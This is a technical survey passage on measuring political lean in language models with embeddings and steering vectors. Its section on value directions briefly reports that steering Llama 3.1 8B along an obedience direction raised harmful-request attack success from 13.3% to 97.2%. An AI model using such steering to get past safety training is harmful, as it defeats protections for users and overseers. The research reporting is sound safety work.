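Neither study measured a lean. Rauba and colleagues' effect size is never negative, so it shows how much two sets of answers differ but not in which direction. A model could differ significantly from its reference on every topic, but to the left on half of them and to the right on the rest. A test for lean has to keep the difference vectors and check whether they point the same way across topics.

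### The reference is a choice

One objection to a reference-based test is that choosing the reference means deciding what counts as neutral. The same model could lean left compared with US voters, right compared with university students and neither way compared with another model, and the data can't determine which comparison matters.

But the other null hypotheses also require choosing a reference. A test of symmetry requires a centre, and moving the centre of a political map can reverse a model's direction. Naming the reference shows readers what was chosen and lets them check the claim. For example, others can test the claim "This model is to the left of a 2026 sample of US voters on these 50 topics" with the same data, or repeat the test with a different sample.

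Davey and colleagues used about three volunteers per prompt, from a public collection of conversations, as their reference. In 12 of 13 languages, answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people, but in Basque, the human answers were. A reader who doubts that the volunteers are typical can substitute other people and recompute the gap. Researchers should choose the reference before they see the results, because trying several and reporting the most striking one would make the p-value meaningless.

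The difference from the reference also has to be political. In Davey and colleagues' data, the models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human answers 585, so difference vectors between them would partly reflect length. Measuring the differences along a separately established left–right axis before flipping their signs would reduce this problem.

Another option is to compare models only with each other. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models binary choices on two axes of cultural values. The models' scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale when conditions such as role and topic changed, but their rank order stayed stable. On this test, rankings are therefore more dependable than scores, but they can't reveal a lean that all the models share.

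## How uneven embedding spaces can look like a lean

Embedding models tend to give unrelated texts similar directions. Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy, and it can make R̄ high even when the answers share no opinion.

Ren, Sun and Liang (2026), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the unit embeddings of 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia. The length of the average, R̄, was 0.19 with MiniLM, a small embedding model, and 0.85 with the larger e5-large-instruct. For 100,000 uniformly distributed directions, R̄ would be about 0.003. A shared opinion doesn't explain these higher values, because the sentences come from all over the encyclopedia.

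Even MiniLM's 0.19 would lead a test to reject uniformity decisively. For 200 such sentences in MiniLM's 384 dimensions, the Rayleigh statistic would average about 100 standard deviations above its expected value under uniformity.

A large baseline can also hide a real lean. Suppose all embeddings share a component of length 0.85, and a model's answers also share a component of length 0.1 in a perpendicular, political direction. The lean raises R̄ only from 0.85 to 0.856.

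### From narrow cones to a few dominant entries

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared randomly chosen words in three language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine between these words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last of the 12 layers. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted this average, as a baseline, from other measurements. For example, if random words average 0.99, an average cosine of 0.95 between different uses of one word means that those uses are less alike than random words.

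*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) splits the cosine into contributions from each of a vector's 768 entries. One to five entries often dominated it. In the eleventh layer of the model XLNet, one entry supplied more than 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. The values of the dominant entries depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text, and setting these entries to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. An R̄ computed from raw activations could therefore mostly reflect punctuation.

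Subtracting the average vector didn't fix the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the dominant entries also varied far more than the others. Subtracting the average and then dividing each entry by its standard deviation worked best.

Newer models still have the problem, though to very different degrees. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares six recent language models and finds that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as the next highest. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 for Mamba-130M, which doesn't use the transformer design of most language models. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (Biswas, Gupta and Mukherjee, 2026) tests three specialist biomedical models and reports cosines of 0.77 to 0.93 between a phrase about the hormone cortisol and one about the stock market. A baseline measured on one model therefore can't be used for another.

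Researchers no longer see anisotropy as purely a defect. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that a perfectly even space can conflict with grouping texts into clusters, and suggests that the unevenness may help models generalize. Researchers can measure a lean in an uneven space, but they need to separate the direction that all texts share from the one that reflects opinion.

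### Removing the shared mean

Ren and colleagues treat each embedding as the sum of a shared mean vector and a part specific to the text. The shared mean comes largely from the embedding model. For e5-large-instruct, the mean over ten languages is only 13° from the English mean. Adding an instruction before each sentence turned the mean by 8° when the instruction was to retrieve web passages and by 30° when it was to classify the text.

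There are several ways to remove the shared mean. Suppose it is (0.8, 0) and one text has the embedding (0.96, 0.28).

1. Subtracting the mean leaves (0.16, 0.28), which becomes (0.50, 0.87) when scaled back to length 1. Every text loses the same vector, so this text, which lay unusually close to the shared direction, keeps part of it.
2. Projecting out the mean direction removes each text's entire component along it. This leaves (0, 0.28), or (0, 1) after scaling.
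3. Removing top components starts by subtracting the mean. It then finds the directions along which the remaining vectors vary most and deletes one or more of them.
4. Whitening also starts by subtracting the mean, but then stretches or shrinks the principal components until they all have the same variance.

Projecting out the mean has a small advantage over subtracting it. Any estimate of the mean contains some error, and projecting largely cancels errors in the mean's length.

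Ren and colleagues tested these corrections on five embedding models, using 333 to 462 standard tasks per model, such as classification and retrieval. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Embedding model | Length of shared mean | Subtract | Project out | Remove one top component | Whiten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | −5.18 |
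| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | −0.64 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | −1.79 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.70 |
| MiniLM | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Whitening hurt all five models. It enlarges directions in which texts barely differ, and much of that variation is probably noise. The milder corrections helped the four models with a long shared mean and did almost nothing for MiniLM. Deleting a random direction had practically no effect, so the gains depended on which direction was removed.

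In a larger test with 38 models, projecting out the mean clearly improved classification in 29 and clearly worsened it in none. The benefit tended to grow with the length of the shared mean (correlation 0.72). But after early results suggested this pattern, Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with means at least 0.5 long. We therefore can't use this sample to estimate how common long means are, or how often the correction would help a typical model. Retrieval results were less consistent, with four models getting clearly worse and five models from the Snowflake family accounting for about 80% of the total effect.

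None of these tasks measures a lean, so the scores show only that removing one direction does little damage to an embedding's general usefulness. Removing it can still delete a lean if the mean is computed from the wrong texts.

### The trap in centring

Suppose 200 answers in 768 dimensions share a component of 0.3 towards the left and otherwise point at random. Their R̄ will be about 0.31. Subtracting the answers' own average from each one makes the new average exactly zero. The resulting vectors all have nearly the same length, so scaling them back to length 1 changes little and R̄ ends up near 0, as it would for a model that leaned equally far to the right.

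This happened to the 26 models on the Political Compass, whose R̄ fell from 0.96 to 0.10 when their own average became the centre. Whitening a set of answers with its own statistics is worse, because it also removes the axis that the Bingham test is designed to detect.

Pooling the answers of two models and subtracting the pooled average creates a different error. If both models lean left but one leans further, their average positions end up on opposite sides of zero, and the milder model looks right-wing.

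The mean therefore has to come from texts outside the answers under test. Wikipedia sentences meet this condition but differ from political answers in many ways. Changing only the embedding instruction can also shift the mean a great deal. Ren and colleagues' figures imply that subtracting the mean for plain sentences from embeddings made with the classification instruction would leave a shared vector that has nothing to do with opinion. Its length would be 0.46, more than twice that of MiniLM's whole shared mean.

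A better reference would match the answers in language, instruction and format. It could consist of people's answers to the same questions, or of equal numbers of statements for and against each policy. The measured lean is then relative to that reference.

Scaling vectors back to length 1 after subtracting the average can reverse a result. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* re-examines an experiment in which writers who received an AI-generated idea wrote stories that were more alike than those of unaided writers. Embeddings of the 293 stories from three models confirmed this, but after subtracting the pooled average and rescaling, all three showed the opposite. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the pooled average, so subtraction left them with short vectors, and rescaling these to length 1 amplified their noise. The original effect reappeared when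 similarity was measured without rescaling, as the squared distance from each story to the average of the others in its group. A study of lean can guard against the same problem by also averaging the differences without rescaling them.

### A zero average isn't an even spread

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) argue in *IsoScore* that the average cosine is the wrong measure of how evenly embeddings use a space. Subtracting the mean brings the average cosine close to 0 but doesn't change the shape of the cloud of points, so a long, thin cloud stays long and thin.

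Their alternative, IsoScore, ignores the mean and uses only the variances along the principal components. It rests on an estimate of how many dimensions the data use evenly, which simplifies to

dimensions in use = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances).

IsoScore first estimates how many dimensions a cloud of embeddings uses. The estimate is 3 when three dimensions have equal variance, but only 1.03 when two dimensions have variances of 75 and 1, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. The average cosine doesn't reveal this unevenness, since it is 0 for a centred cloud with this shape. IsoScore then rescales the estimate so that 0 means one dimension and 1 means all of them. GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT all scored below 0.18 in every layer.

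The number of dimensions in use also determines how much R̄ varies by chance. If n centred unit vectors have no lean, nR̄² averages 1 and has a standard deviation of about √(2/k), where k is the number of dimensions in use. This is 0.05 if the vectors use all 768 dimensions evenly, but 0.45 if k is 10. Unlike a test based on sign flips, the Rayleigh test would then treat a fluctuation of one standard deviation as almost nine, even after a correct subtraction.

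### Topic outweighs opinion

Once the shared mean is removed, much of what remains in an embedding reflects the text's topic. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven embedding models on positive and negative sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier identified the sentiment from the embedding with up to 91.3% accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between two sentences with the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two with opposite sentiments.

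This gap determines how much a consistent sentiment can add to an average vector. Half the distance between the average positive and negative embeddings is √(gap/2), which is between 0.04 and 0.18 here. MiniLM has a gap of 0.015 on one set of reviews, so its half-distance is 0.09. Even if every sentence were positive, sentiment would add a component only about half as long as MiniLM's shared mean of 0.19.

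Political answers may behave differently from film reviews, but embedding models show a similar weakness with arguments. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested models by giving them a claim and an instruction to find arguments on one side of it. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2%, but it also made the model less sensitive to the topic. In another test set, the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested side of a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

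The R̄ of whole-answer embeddings depends heavily on the mix of topics in the questions. If 40 of 50 questions are about the economy, R̄ will probably be higher than if the questions are spread evenly across ten topics, whatever the model answers.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* found this effect in two political forums on Reddit. Comments in different threads became more alike around 30 major US political events, and this increase was gone by the sixth week. After the researchers removed each week's main direction of variation, which mostly reflected the news, similarity no longer rose around the events. People were talking about the same events but hadn't begun to write about them in a more similar way.

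The classifier's accuracy suggests that measuring answers along a left–right axis learned from labelled texts would avoid much of this problem, because such an axis leaves out most of the topic content.

### Length

Many embedding models average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, which makes longer texts more alike. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, explain this by treating each token's vector as a shared vector plus random noise. Averaging n tokens leaves the shared vector unchanged and divides the typical size of the noise by √n. The expected cosine between texts of m and n tokens is then about

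1/√[(1 + q/m)(1 + q/n)],

where q is the average squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the shared vector.

In their demonstration with random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, q is about 41. The formula then gives a cosine of 0.33 for two texts of 20 tokens, 0.71 for two of 100 and 0.91 for two of 400, although the "texts" have no content. In the language model Mistral 7B, the ratio of the two lengths explained 23% of the variation in cosine between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German.

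*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the crowding to averaging over changes of meaning, and argues that length itself may not be the cause. It compares passages that repeat one sentence with passages that join different sentences. The two explanations are compatible, since repeating a sentence adds no new noise to average out. If the paper is right, a long answer that keeps to one point should drift less towards the shared direction than one that covers many.

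Subtracting the mean (centring) doesn't solve the problem. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* repeated its test of shortened comments with the model DeBERTa. After centring, the comments' average cosine was 0.34 at ten words, 0.03 at 40 and 0.32 at 150, because very short and very long comments each occupied a separate region. Comparing only texts of similar length worked better.

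The same study also checked an earlier analysis of the forums, which had suggested that conservative comments became more alike than liberal ones after ChatGPT's release. The researchers replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group or month, which kept the lengths but discarded the authors, topics and dates. The replacements reproduced 81% of the apparent difference. A study of lean could run the same check by replacing each answer with an unrelated text of the same length and recomputing R̄. If R̄ hardly changes, the original value is not evidence of a lean.

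Mitra and Kumar recommend centred kernel alignment instead, which compares whole tables of token vectors without averaging them first. It requires matching tokens between the texts, which may not be possible with two free-text answers. It also has no sign, so it can't show which way an answer leans.

### House style

A language model's answers can share habits of style, such as polite openings or bullet points, which also affect their embeddings. Such effects can be strong. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) grouped US senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills by their embeddings. Some groups consisted mostly of tweets and others mostly of bill summaries, because differences between the sources outweighed differences in subject.

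One correction uses an algorithm that removes all linear information about a text's source while changing the embeddings as little as possible. In tests with newspaper articles, bills and executive orders, groups of texts matched subjects better after this correction for all ten embedding models. In one multilingual search test, the share of documents whose counterpart came up first rose from 18% to 83%.

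Using this correction when measuring a lean causes the same problem as centring. If the sources are "model" and "human", removing all linear information about the source makes the average model embedding equal to the average human one, which removes any average difference in opinion along with the difference in style. Fan and colleagues also caution that the algorithm can distort content correlated with the source.

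A researcher could instead estimate the style from answers with no political content. The average difference between a model's recipes and people's recipes, for example, should contain much of the model's style but little of its political leaning. The researcher could then subtract it from the average difference on political questions. But if the model writes more cautiously about politics than about cooking, some of its style will remain in the result.

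### What matched pairs remove

Difference vectors, whether between a model's answer and a person's or between two opposed statements, remove some of these confounds and leave others.

| Confound | What happens in the difference vector |
|---|---|
| Shared mean | Cancels if both texts have the same embedding model, language and instruction |
| Topic | Mostly cancels, unless the two texts discuss different aspects of the question |
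| Length | Remains if one side is consistently longer |
| House style | Cancels if one writer produced both texts; remains when comparing a model with people |
| Wording tied to one side | Remains |
| Uneven spread | Remains, so the uniform threshold for R̄ is still wrong |

A difference in length between model and human answers can look like a lean. Suppose the model's answers have 400 tokens and the human answers 100, about the ratio in Davey and colleagues' data, and both consist of Mitra and Kumar's random vectors. After scaling to unit norm, the longer texts have an average cosine of 0.95 with the shared direction and the shorter ones 0.84, so the difference vectors tend to point slightly along that direction. Over 200 questions, R̄ would be about 0.19, compared with the 0.07 expected by chance, and a sign-flip test would reject symmetry even though the answers differ only in length.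 Cutting both answers to the same number of tokens before embedding them would remove this effect.

Wording can have an even stronger effect. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracts the embedding of "X" from the embedding of "not X" for many concepts. The difference vectors had an average pairwise cosine of 0.62, which corresponds to an R̄ of about 0.79 in a large set. If the conservative statement in every pair were the liberal one with "not" added, most of the agreement between the pairs could come from negation. Putting the "not" in the liberal statement in half the pairs would cancel its effect in the average and leave any consistent political difference.

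## What steering vectors show about shared directions

Difference vectors taken from a model's activations can also change its answers. Their average over many matched pairs is a steering vector, and adding it to the activations shifts the model towards one side of the pairs. Steering works best when the individual differences point the same way, so steering researchers have tested a measure closely related to R̄ on dozens of behaviours.

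### Building a steering vector

The standard method, Contrastive Activation Addition, uses questions with two possible answers, only one of which matches the target behaviour. If the behaviour is honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "yes" as the matching answer.

1. Add the matching answer to the question, run the text through the model and record the activation at the answer token in one layer.
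2. Repeat this with the other answer.
3. Subtract the second activation from the first to get a difference vector.
4. Average the difference vectors over all the questions. The result is the steering vector.
5. When the model answers new questions, add the steering vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to its activations at the same layer.

The subtraction keeps the difference between the answer tokens. If the matching answer always had the label (A), the steering vector would partly represent the letter A, so the matching answer's label has to vary.

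### The link to R̄

Directional agreement is the average cosine between the difference vectors and the steering vector s. It follows the same formula as the average position of answers along a political axis, with R̄ and the mean direction calculated from the differences scaled to length 1:

directional agreement = R̄ × (cosine between the mean direction and s).

Directional agreement is at most R̄, because a cosine is never above 1. The two are equal when s points along the mean direction of the unit vectors, which happens if all the differences have the same length.

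The steering vector s and the mean direction can differ in direction because s averages the differences at full length, while the mean direction is computed from unit vectors. Suppose three differences lie along one line and have the values 10, −1 and −1. As unit vectors they are +1, −1 and −1, so R̄ is 0.33 and the mean direction is negative. But the steering vector is 8/3, which is positive because the one large difference outweighs the two small ones, so the directional agreement is −0.33.

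Such extreme cases are probably rare. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) plotted the lengths of the differences for 36 datasets, and every distribution was roughly bell-shaped. Directional agreement should therefore be close to R̄.

Disagreement also shortens the steering vector, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. Dividing the length of s by the average length of the differences gives another version of R̄ that weights each difference by its length. This ratio is 0.67 in the example. Braun plotted its inverse, which tended to be closest to 1 in the datasets where steering worked best.

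Directional agreement has the same upward bias as R̄, so with 250 questions, differences in random directions would have an agreement of about 0.06. Agreement also depends on how the answers are paired. Shuffling the pairs will usually lower it by mixing differences between questions into the individual differences. The steering vector stays the same, because it equals the average matching activation minus the average non-matching one.

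### Agreement predicts steering

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested the method on the chat version of Llama 2 7B, using 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality, its political and ethical attitudes, and potentially dangerous behaviour. They built each steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. For each test question, they measured how much steering changed the gap between the model's raw scores for the matching and non-matching answers.

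Steering worked on average, but it moved about a third of the test samples the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and 50% is about what steering in a random direction would produce. Datasets with higher directional agreement had larger average shifts and fewer samples that moved the wrong way.

The steering vector pushes every activation in the same direction. If a question's own difference vector is more than 90° from that direction, the push moves its activation away from the matching answer. This explanation assumes that the model's choice depends on the activation's position along that question's difference vector, which is only roughly true.

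The researchers also built the vectors with seven prompt types, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. No prompt type clearly outperformed the others. Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.86 (angles of 86° to 31°). Sampling noise doesn't explain this, because vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 questions with the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99.

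Different reasonable methods can find different steering vectors for the same behaviour. Vectors for a single behaviour can have a cosine below 0.3 when they come from different prompt types, so a cosine of 0.3 between a vector for taxes and a vector for immigration doesn't by itself show that the model treats the two issues differently. Comparisons between topics therefore need the same prompt type throughout.

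Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They measured steerability as the rate at which the gap between the two answers' scores grows with the strength of steering. They compared it with directional agreement, which they call mean alignment, and with a signal-to-noise ratio:

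signal-to-noise ratio = (squared length of s) / (total variance of the matching activations + total variance of the others).

The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with steerability.

| Model | Directional agreement | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 |
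| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

The two measures do about equally well, which is unsurprising because R̄ and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) are related. If the activations for the two answers vary independently, the squared length of s divided by the average squared length of a difference equals SNR/(1 + SNR). The square root of this quotient is close to R̄ when the differences have similar lengths. An SNR of 1 would then correspond to an R̄ of about 0.71, and an SNR of 0.1 to about 0.30.

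Each data point in these correlations is one dataset at one layer of a model. Layers of the same model aren't independent, so the points provide less evidence than the same number of independent points would. After Bhattarai and Alhanai removed differences between datasets, the correlations with all six models pooled were still 0.65 for agreement and 0.74 for the signal-to-noise ratio.

They also tested whether these measures indicate that a steering vector points in the right direction. No one knows the true direction for a behaviour in a real model, so they made artificial activations from a known direction plus a few randomly chosen others. They then computed steering vectors in the usual way and measured the cosine between each vector and the known direction. This cosine had a rank correlation of 0.90 with directional agreement and 0.91 with the signal-to-noise ratio. Its correlation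 with the number of other directions was much weaker, at −0.33.

The artificial pairs differed systematically only along the known direction, whereas real pairs can have other consistent differences, such as length, that also raise agreement.

### Size is not agreement

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict these results. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including talking like a pirate, deceiving people and impersonating Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each free-text answer showed the behaviour. The separation between positive and negative examples correlated with the average rating at only −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes correlations as high as those in the table.

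Both results can hold, because a separation can be large without being consistent. Ten differences of length 1 that all point the same way give a steering vector of length 1 and a directional agreement of 1. Ten differences of length 20 that mostly cancel could give a longer steering vector, of length 5, with an agreement of only 0.25.

The studies also define success differently. Bas and Novak used the rating that the answers reached, not the change from the unsteered model, so a trait the model already shows can score well even if the vector has little effect. Their ratings rose with moderate steering and then fell as it got stronger. A longer vector steers more strongly at the same setting, so it may pass the peak sooner. They also describe the separation both as a difference between activations and as a difference between the examples' trait ratings, so it is unclear which one they correlated.

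Size may still carry some information. In Braun's 36 datasets, the easier behaviours to steer tended to have longer difference vectors.

Bas and Novak also report that as they added examples, the separation shrank but steering improved. The bias that inflates R̄ in small samples can explain this, because it also lengthens steering vectors built from few examples. With more examples, the vector gets shorter but its direction becomes more accurate.

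### Is there one political direction?

If leanings on different topics share a direction, steering vectors built separately for taxes, immigration and abortion should have a high R̄. Most studies of political directions instead build one vector from many topics and test how widely it works.

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Evans and Schein found that pushing a model's activations along a certain direction moved its text to the political left or right. They first prompted the model to write a statement by a named member of the US Congress and recorded the activations just before the statement began. They then used regression to find the direction that best predicted the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, a position from liberal to conservative that political scientists calculate from votes in Congress. Zhang describes and extends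 this method in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026).

Zhang applied the same kind of direction to other tasks in Llama and Qwen models. It reliably changed how the models judged political bias in text, but it affected simulated votes unevenly. Zhang attributes this to the training that makes models cautious about politics.

The direction has effects across many tasks, which suggests that the tasks share something. But the method couldn't have found separate directions for separate topics, because each politician has a single score. That score also correlates strongly with party, so the direction may partly represent party membership. A model could link a party to its positions on many issues without having a single scale from liberal to conservative.

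A political direction computed from English texts can also steer a model in other languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, computed the difference between the average activations for liberal and conservative English texts in Llama 3.1 8B. They did this separately for each attention head, a component that passes information between tokens, and steered the quarter of the heads that best separated the two sides. The model's Political Compass position moved in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the English prompt, with both liberal and conservative steering. The English vectors also worked in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

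However, the model often stopped giving usable answers. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered it towards the liberal side in Turkish at the same strength, the average number of unusable answers rose from 0.6 to 32.8 out of 62, so its new position on the map rests on fewer than half the propositions. In English the average was never above 1.4. A shift in the overall position also doesn't show that every topic moved, since a strong effect on some propositions could outweigh the opposite effect on others.

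Hu and colleagues compared the vectors for their four political dimensions in Llama 3 8B, looking for separate directions, and found some. With one of their methods, the vector for economic equality, which they count as left-wing, had a correlation of 0.85 at layer 8 with the vector for civil authority, which they count as right-wing. One would expect these vectors to point away from each other. By layer 28 the correlation had fallen to −0.17. They conclude that the model's early layers mix left and right and its later layers separate them.

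Their default convention makes the vector for civil liberty the reverse of the one for civil authority. The two left-wing vectors, equality and liberty, would then have a cosine of −0.85 at layer 8 and 0.17 at layer 28. The corresponding values of R̄ are 0.27 and 0.76, compared with about 0.71 for two unrelated directions. So even at layer 28, the economic and civil vectors are only slightly aligned.

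The result at layer 8 may come partly from the method, which uses the first principal component of the differences. A principal component has no inherent sign. In the early layers, left-wing and right-wing statements have almost the same activations, so it would be easy to orient a component the wrong way, which would turn −0.85 into 0.85.

The test on new statements is stronger evidence against a single direction. A classifier trained on one left–right axis did well on statements like those in its training data but worse on statements from two other sources. Classifiers trained on a single dimension, such as economics, stayed accurate. The left–right classifier had apparently learned features of the original statements that didn't apply elsewhere.

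### Value directions form a rough circle

A lean could also involve broader values, such as security or tradition. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) computed directions for the ten values in Schwartz's circle. They collected answers to 26,334 real user questions from Qwen 2.5 7B and other models. For each value, they took the average activation of answers that expressed it and subtracted the average of answers that didn't. They did this once with ordinary answers and once with a prompt telling the model to prioritise the value.

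For each value, they then found the direction that its two vectors had most in common. Two principal components captured 72.5% of the variation among the ten directions, which formed a rough circle when plotted on these components. The directions matched Schwartz's four broad groups of values fairly well (R² of about 0.6 to 0.7).

Value directions spread around a circle would mostly cancel when averaged, so a model could have well-organised value directions without a single direction common to all of them. But principal component analysis usually subtracts the average first, so this plot can't show whether the ten directions also share a common direction.

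Han and colleagues did find a shared direction elsewhere. For each of ten values, they took the vector for prompted answers and subtracted the vector for ordinary answers. The ten differences had an average pairwise cosine of 0.476, which gives an R̄ of 0.73, well above the 0.32 expected by chance. Someone who saw only this R̄ might conclude that the model has one underlying value.

The shared direction reflected obedience to instructions. When system prompts pressed Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests, adding this direction to the model's activations raised the attacks' success rate on one standard test from 13.3% to 97.2%. Steering with the direction also made models follow some harmless instructions more closely, such as rules about grammatical gender in translations.

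This is a problem for any political direction built from prompts such as "answer as a conservative". The vector could include a general tendency to play the requested role, which would raise R̄ across topics. Subtracting activations for "answer as a liberal" should cancel much of this tendency because both prompts ask for a role, but subtracting activations for ordinary answers would not.

### Training on one topic

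Fine-tuning gives a different kind of evidence about whether topics are linked. If further training on one topic changes a model's answers on others, the topics must be linked in the model in some way.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. They trained one version on right-leaning answers, another on left-leaning answers and a third on balanced ones. All the answers were in dry academic prose, and they checked that none covered other subjects.

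A language model then rated the political lean of each version's answers on ten other political topics, such as criminal justice and the environment. Compared with the original GPT-4.1, answers shifted an average of 0.19 to the right after right-leaning training and 0.17 to the left after left-leaning training. Answers on everyday subjects such as food and holidays also shifted, but answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. A multiple-choice test without the rating model showed a similar pattern.

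Putting five of the training examples in the original model's prompt reproduced most of the shift on economics but less of the shift on other topics. Fine-tuning therefore did more than activate the model's existing associations between opinions that usually go together.

The effect was weaker in other tests. In Gemma 3 12B, the average shifts were 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general training data, the left-leaning GPT-4.1 still differed significantly from the original on all ten topics, but the right-leaning one did so on only two. The balanced version also moved to the right, so right-wing arguments may not account for all of the rightward shift.

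Two of their results suggest that more than a single left–right direction is involved. A model trained on the musical opinions of a classical music snob moved right on average but left on the environment. The researchers suggest that it had taken on the character of a music professor, whose opinions don't all fall on one side. Models with right-leaning training also chose more often to turn right at a fork in the road or to stir clockwise, which looks more like an association with the word "right" than a political opinion.

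These experiments measured answers, not activations. The results are consistent with a shared political direction, but also with a character or a set of separate links between topics.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, examined the neurons (single units in a model's layers) of four smaller models. For each of six topics, including crime, race and immigration, they fine-tuned a left-wing and a right-wing version and found the neurons whose activations differed most between the two. About 4.35% of all neurons passed the threshold for this difference on every topic, and they called these general political neurons. Another 0.65% were specific to particular topics.

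They then copied the values of these neurons from a right-wing version of the model into the original as it wrote its answers. Copying the general neurons moved Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the right across topics, while copying the neurons for one topic mainly moved its answers on that topic. The general set is nearly seven times as large, which could account for some of its wider effect.

Keeping the general neurons fixed during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by 20% on average. If the spread depended entirely on these neurons, the reduction should have been much larger, unless other neurons took over their function. This suggests that topics partly share a mechanism.

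### Steering doesn't measure a lean

Being able to steer a model's answers in a direction doesn't show that its unsteered answers lean that way. Adding a steering vector usually moves answers one way, and subtracting it moves them the other. Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B both left and right, and they could presumably have done so wherever its unsteered answers fell.

High directional agreement doesn't show that a model has a political lean. A model without one would also need to distinguish left-wing from right-wing text consistently, for example to summarise a debate accurately.

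Tam shifted Llama 3.1 8B's activations left or right while it completed 150 sentences on contested subjects, using a direction that a classifier had learned from tweets by members of Congress. On some subjects, the two shifts produced opposite conclusions. The completion about Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, described it as more equitable after a shift to the left and as a nightmare for taxpayers after a shift to the right. On repealing Obamacare, however, the completion opposed repeal after either shift, and only the people it cited changed.

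Tam then removed each activation's component along the direction. If the model's lean were just its position along this direction, the completions should have become neutral. The completion about Senator Bernie Sanders did, but the one about Medicare for All was still conservative and the one about Obamacare was still left-wing, so the remaining leans don't amount to one consistent lean. Tam suggests that the model may represent partisanship along several directions, that later layers may restore what she removed, or that the lean may be spread throughout the model.

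A researcher could measure a model's political lean by recording its activations while it answers questions on many topics and finding where each answer falls along a political direction. The model would answer without an assigned persona or a push toward either side. Braun uses a scale that puts the average matching example at +1 and the average non-matching example at −1. On a political version of this scale, 0 would be halfway between the average left-wing and right-wing statements the researcher supplied, so the scale would still need an outside reference.

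A model's activations may also suggest a different position from the one it writes. Hu and colleagues asked Mistral 7B about the social impact of taxing the rich to provide for the poor. When they steered the model to the right, "negative" became a likely next word in the middle layers. In the last two layers, "subject" replaced it, possibly as the start of a reply that the question is subjective. The middle-layer activations alone would suggest a right-wing answer, but the user might see no opinion. A study that measures a lean from activations should therefore also check the written answers.

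## What produces a resultant near zero

When R̄ is near zero, the directions of a model's answers cancel almost completely, so the model looks neutral. At least five kinds of behaviour can produce a near-zero R̄, and most have little to do with moderate views.

1. The model refuses to answer. A refusal has no direction, so it either counts as zero or drops out of the average.
2. The model's stances are so weak that their directions are mostly noise.
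3. The model takes strong stances that point in many different directions.
4. The model takes strong stances in two opposite directions.
5. The model responds to the format of the question instead of its content, for example by always choosing the first option.

Counting refusals as zero can bring the average close to zero even when most of the answers lean one way. Suppose a model answers only 10 of 100 questions and takes the left-wing side on eight of them. If the refusals count as zero, the average is 0.06 to the left. If they are excluded, it is 0.6 to the left, but chance alone would produce an average of about 0.32 in either direction with only ten answers. A study should therefore report the share of questions answered.

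### One hundred topics on two axes

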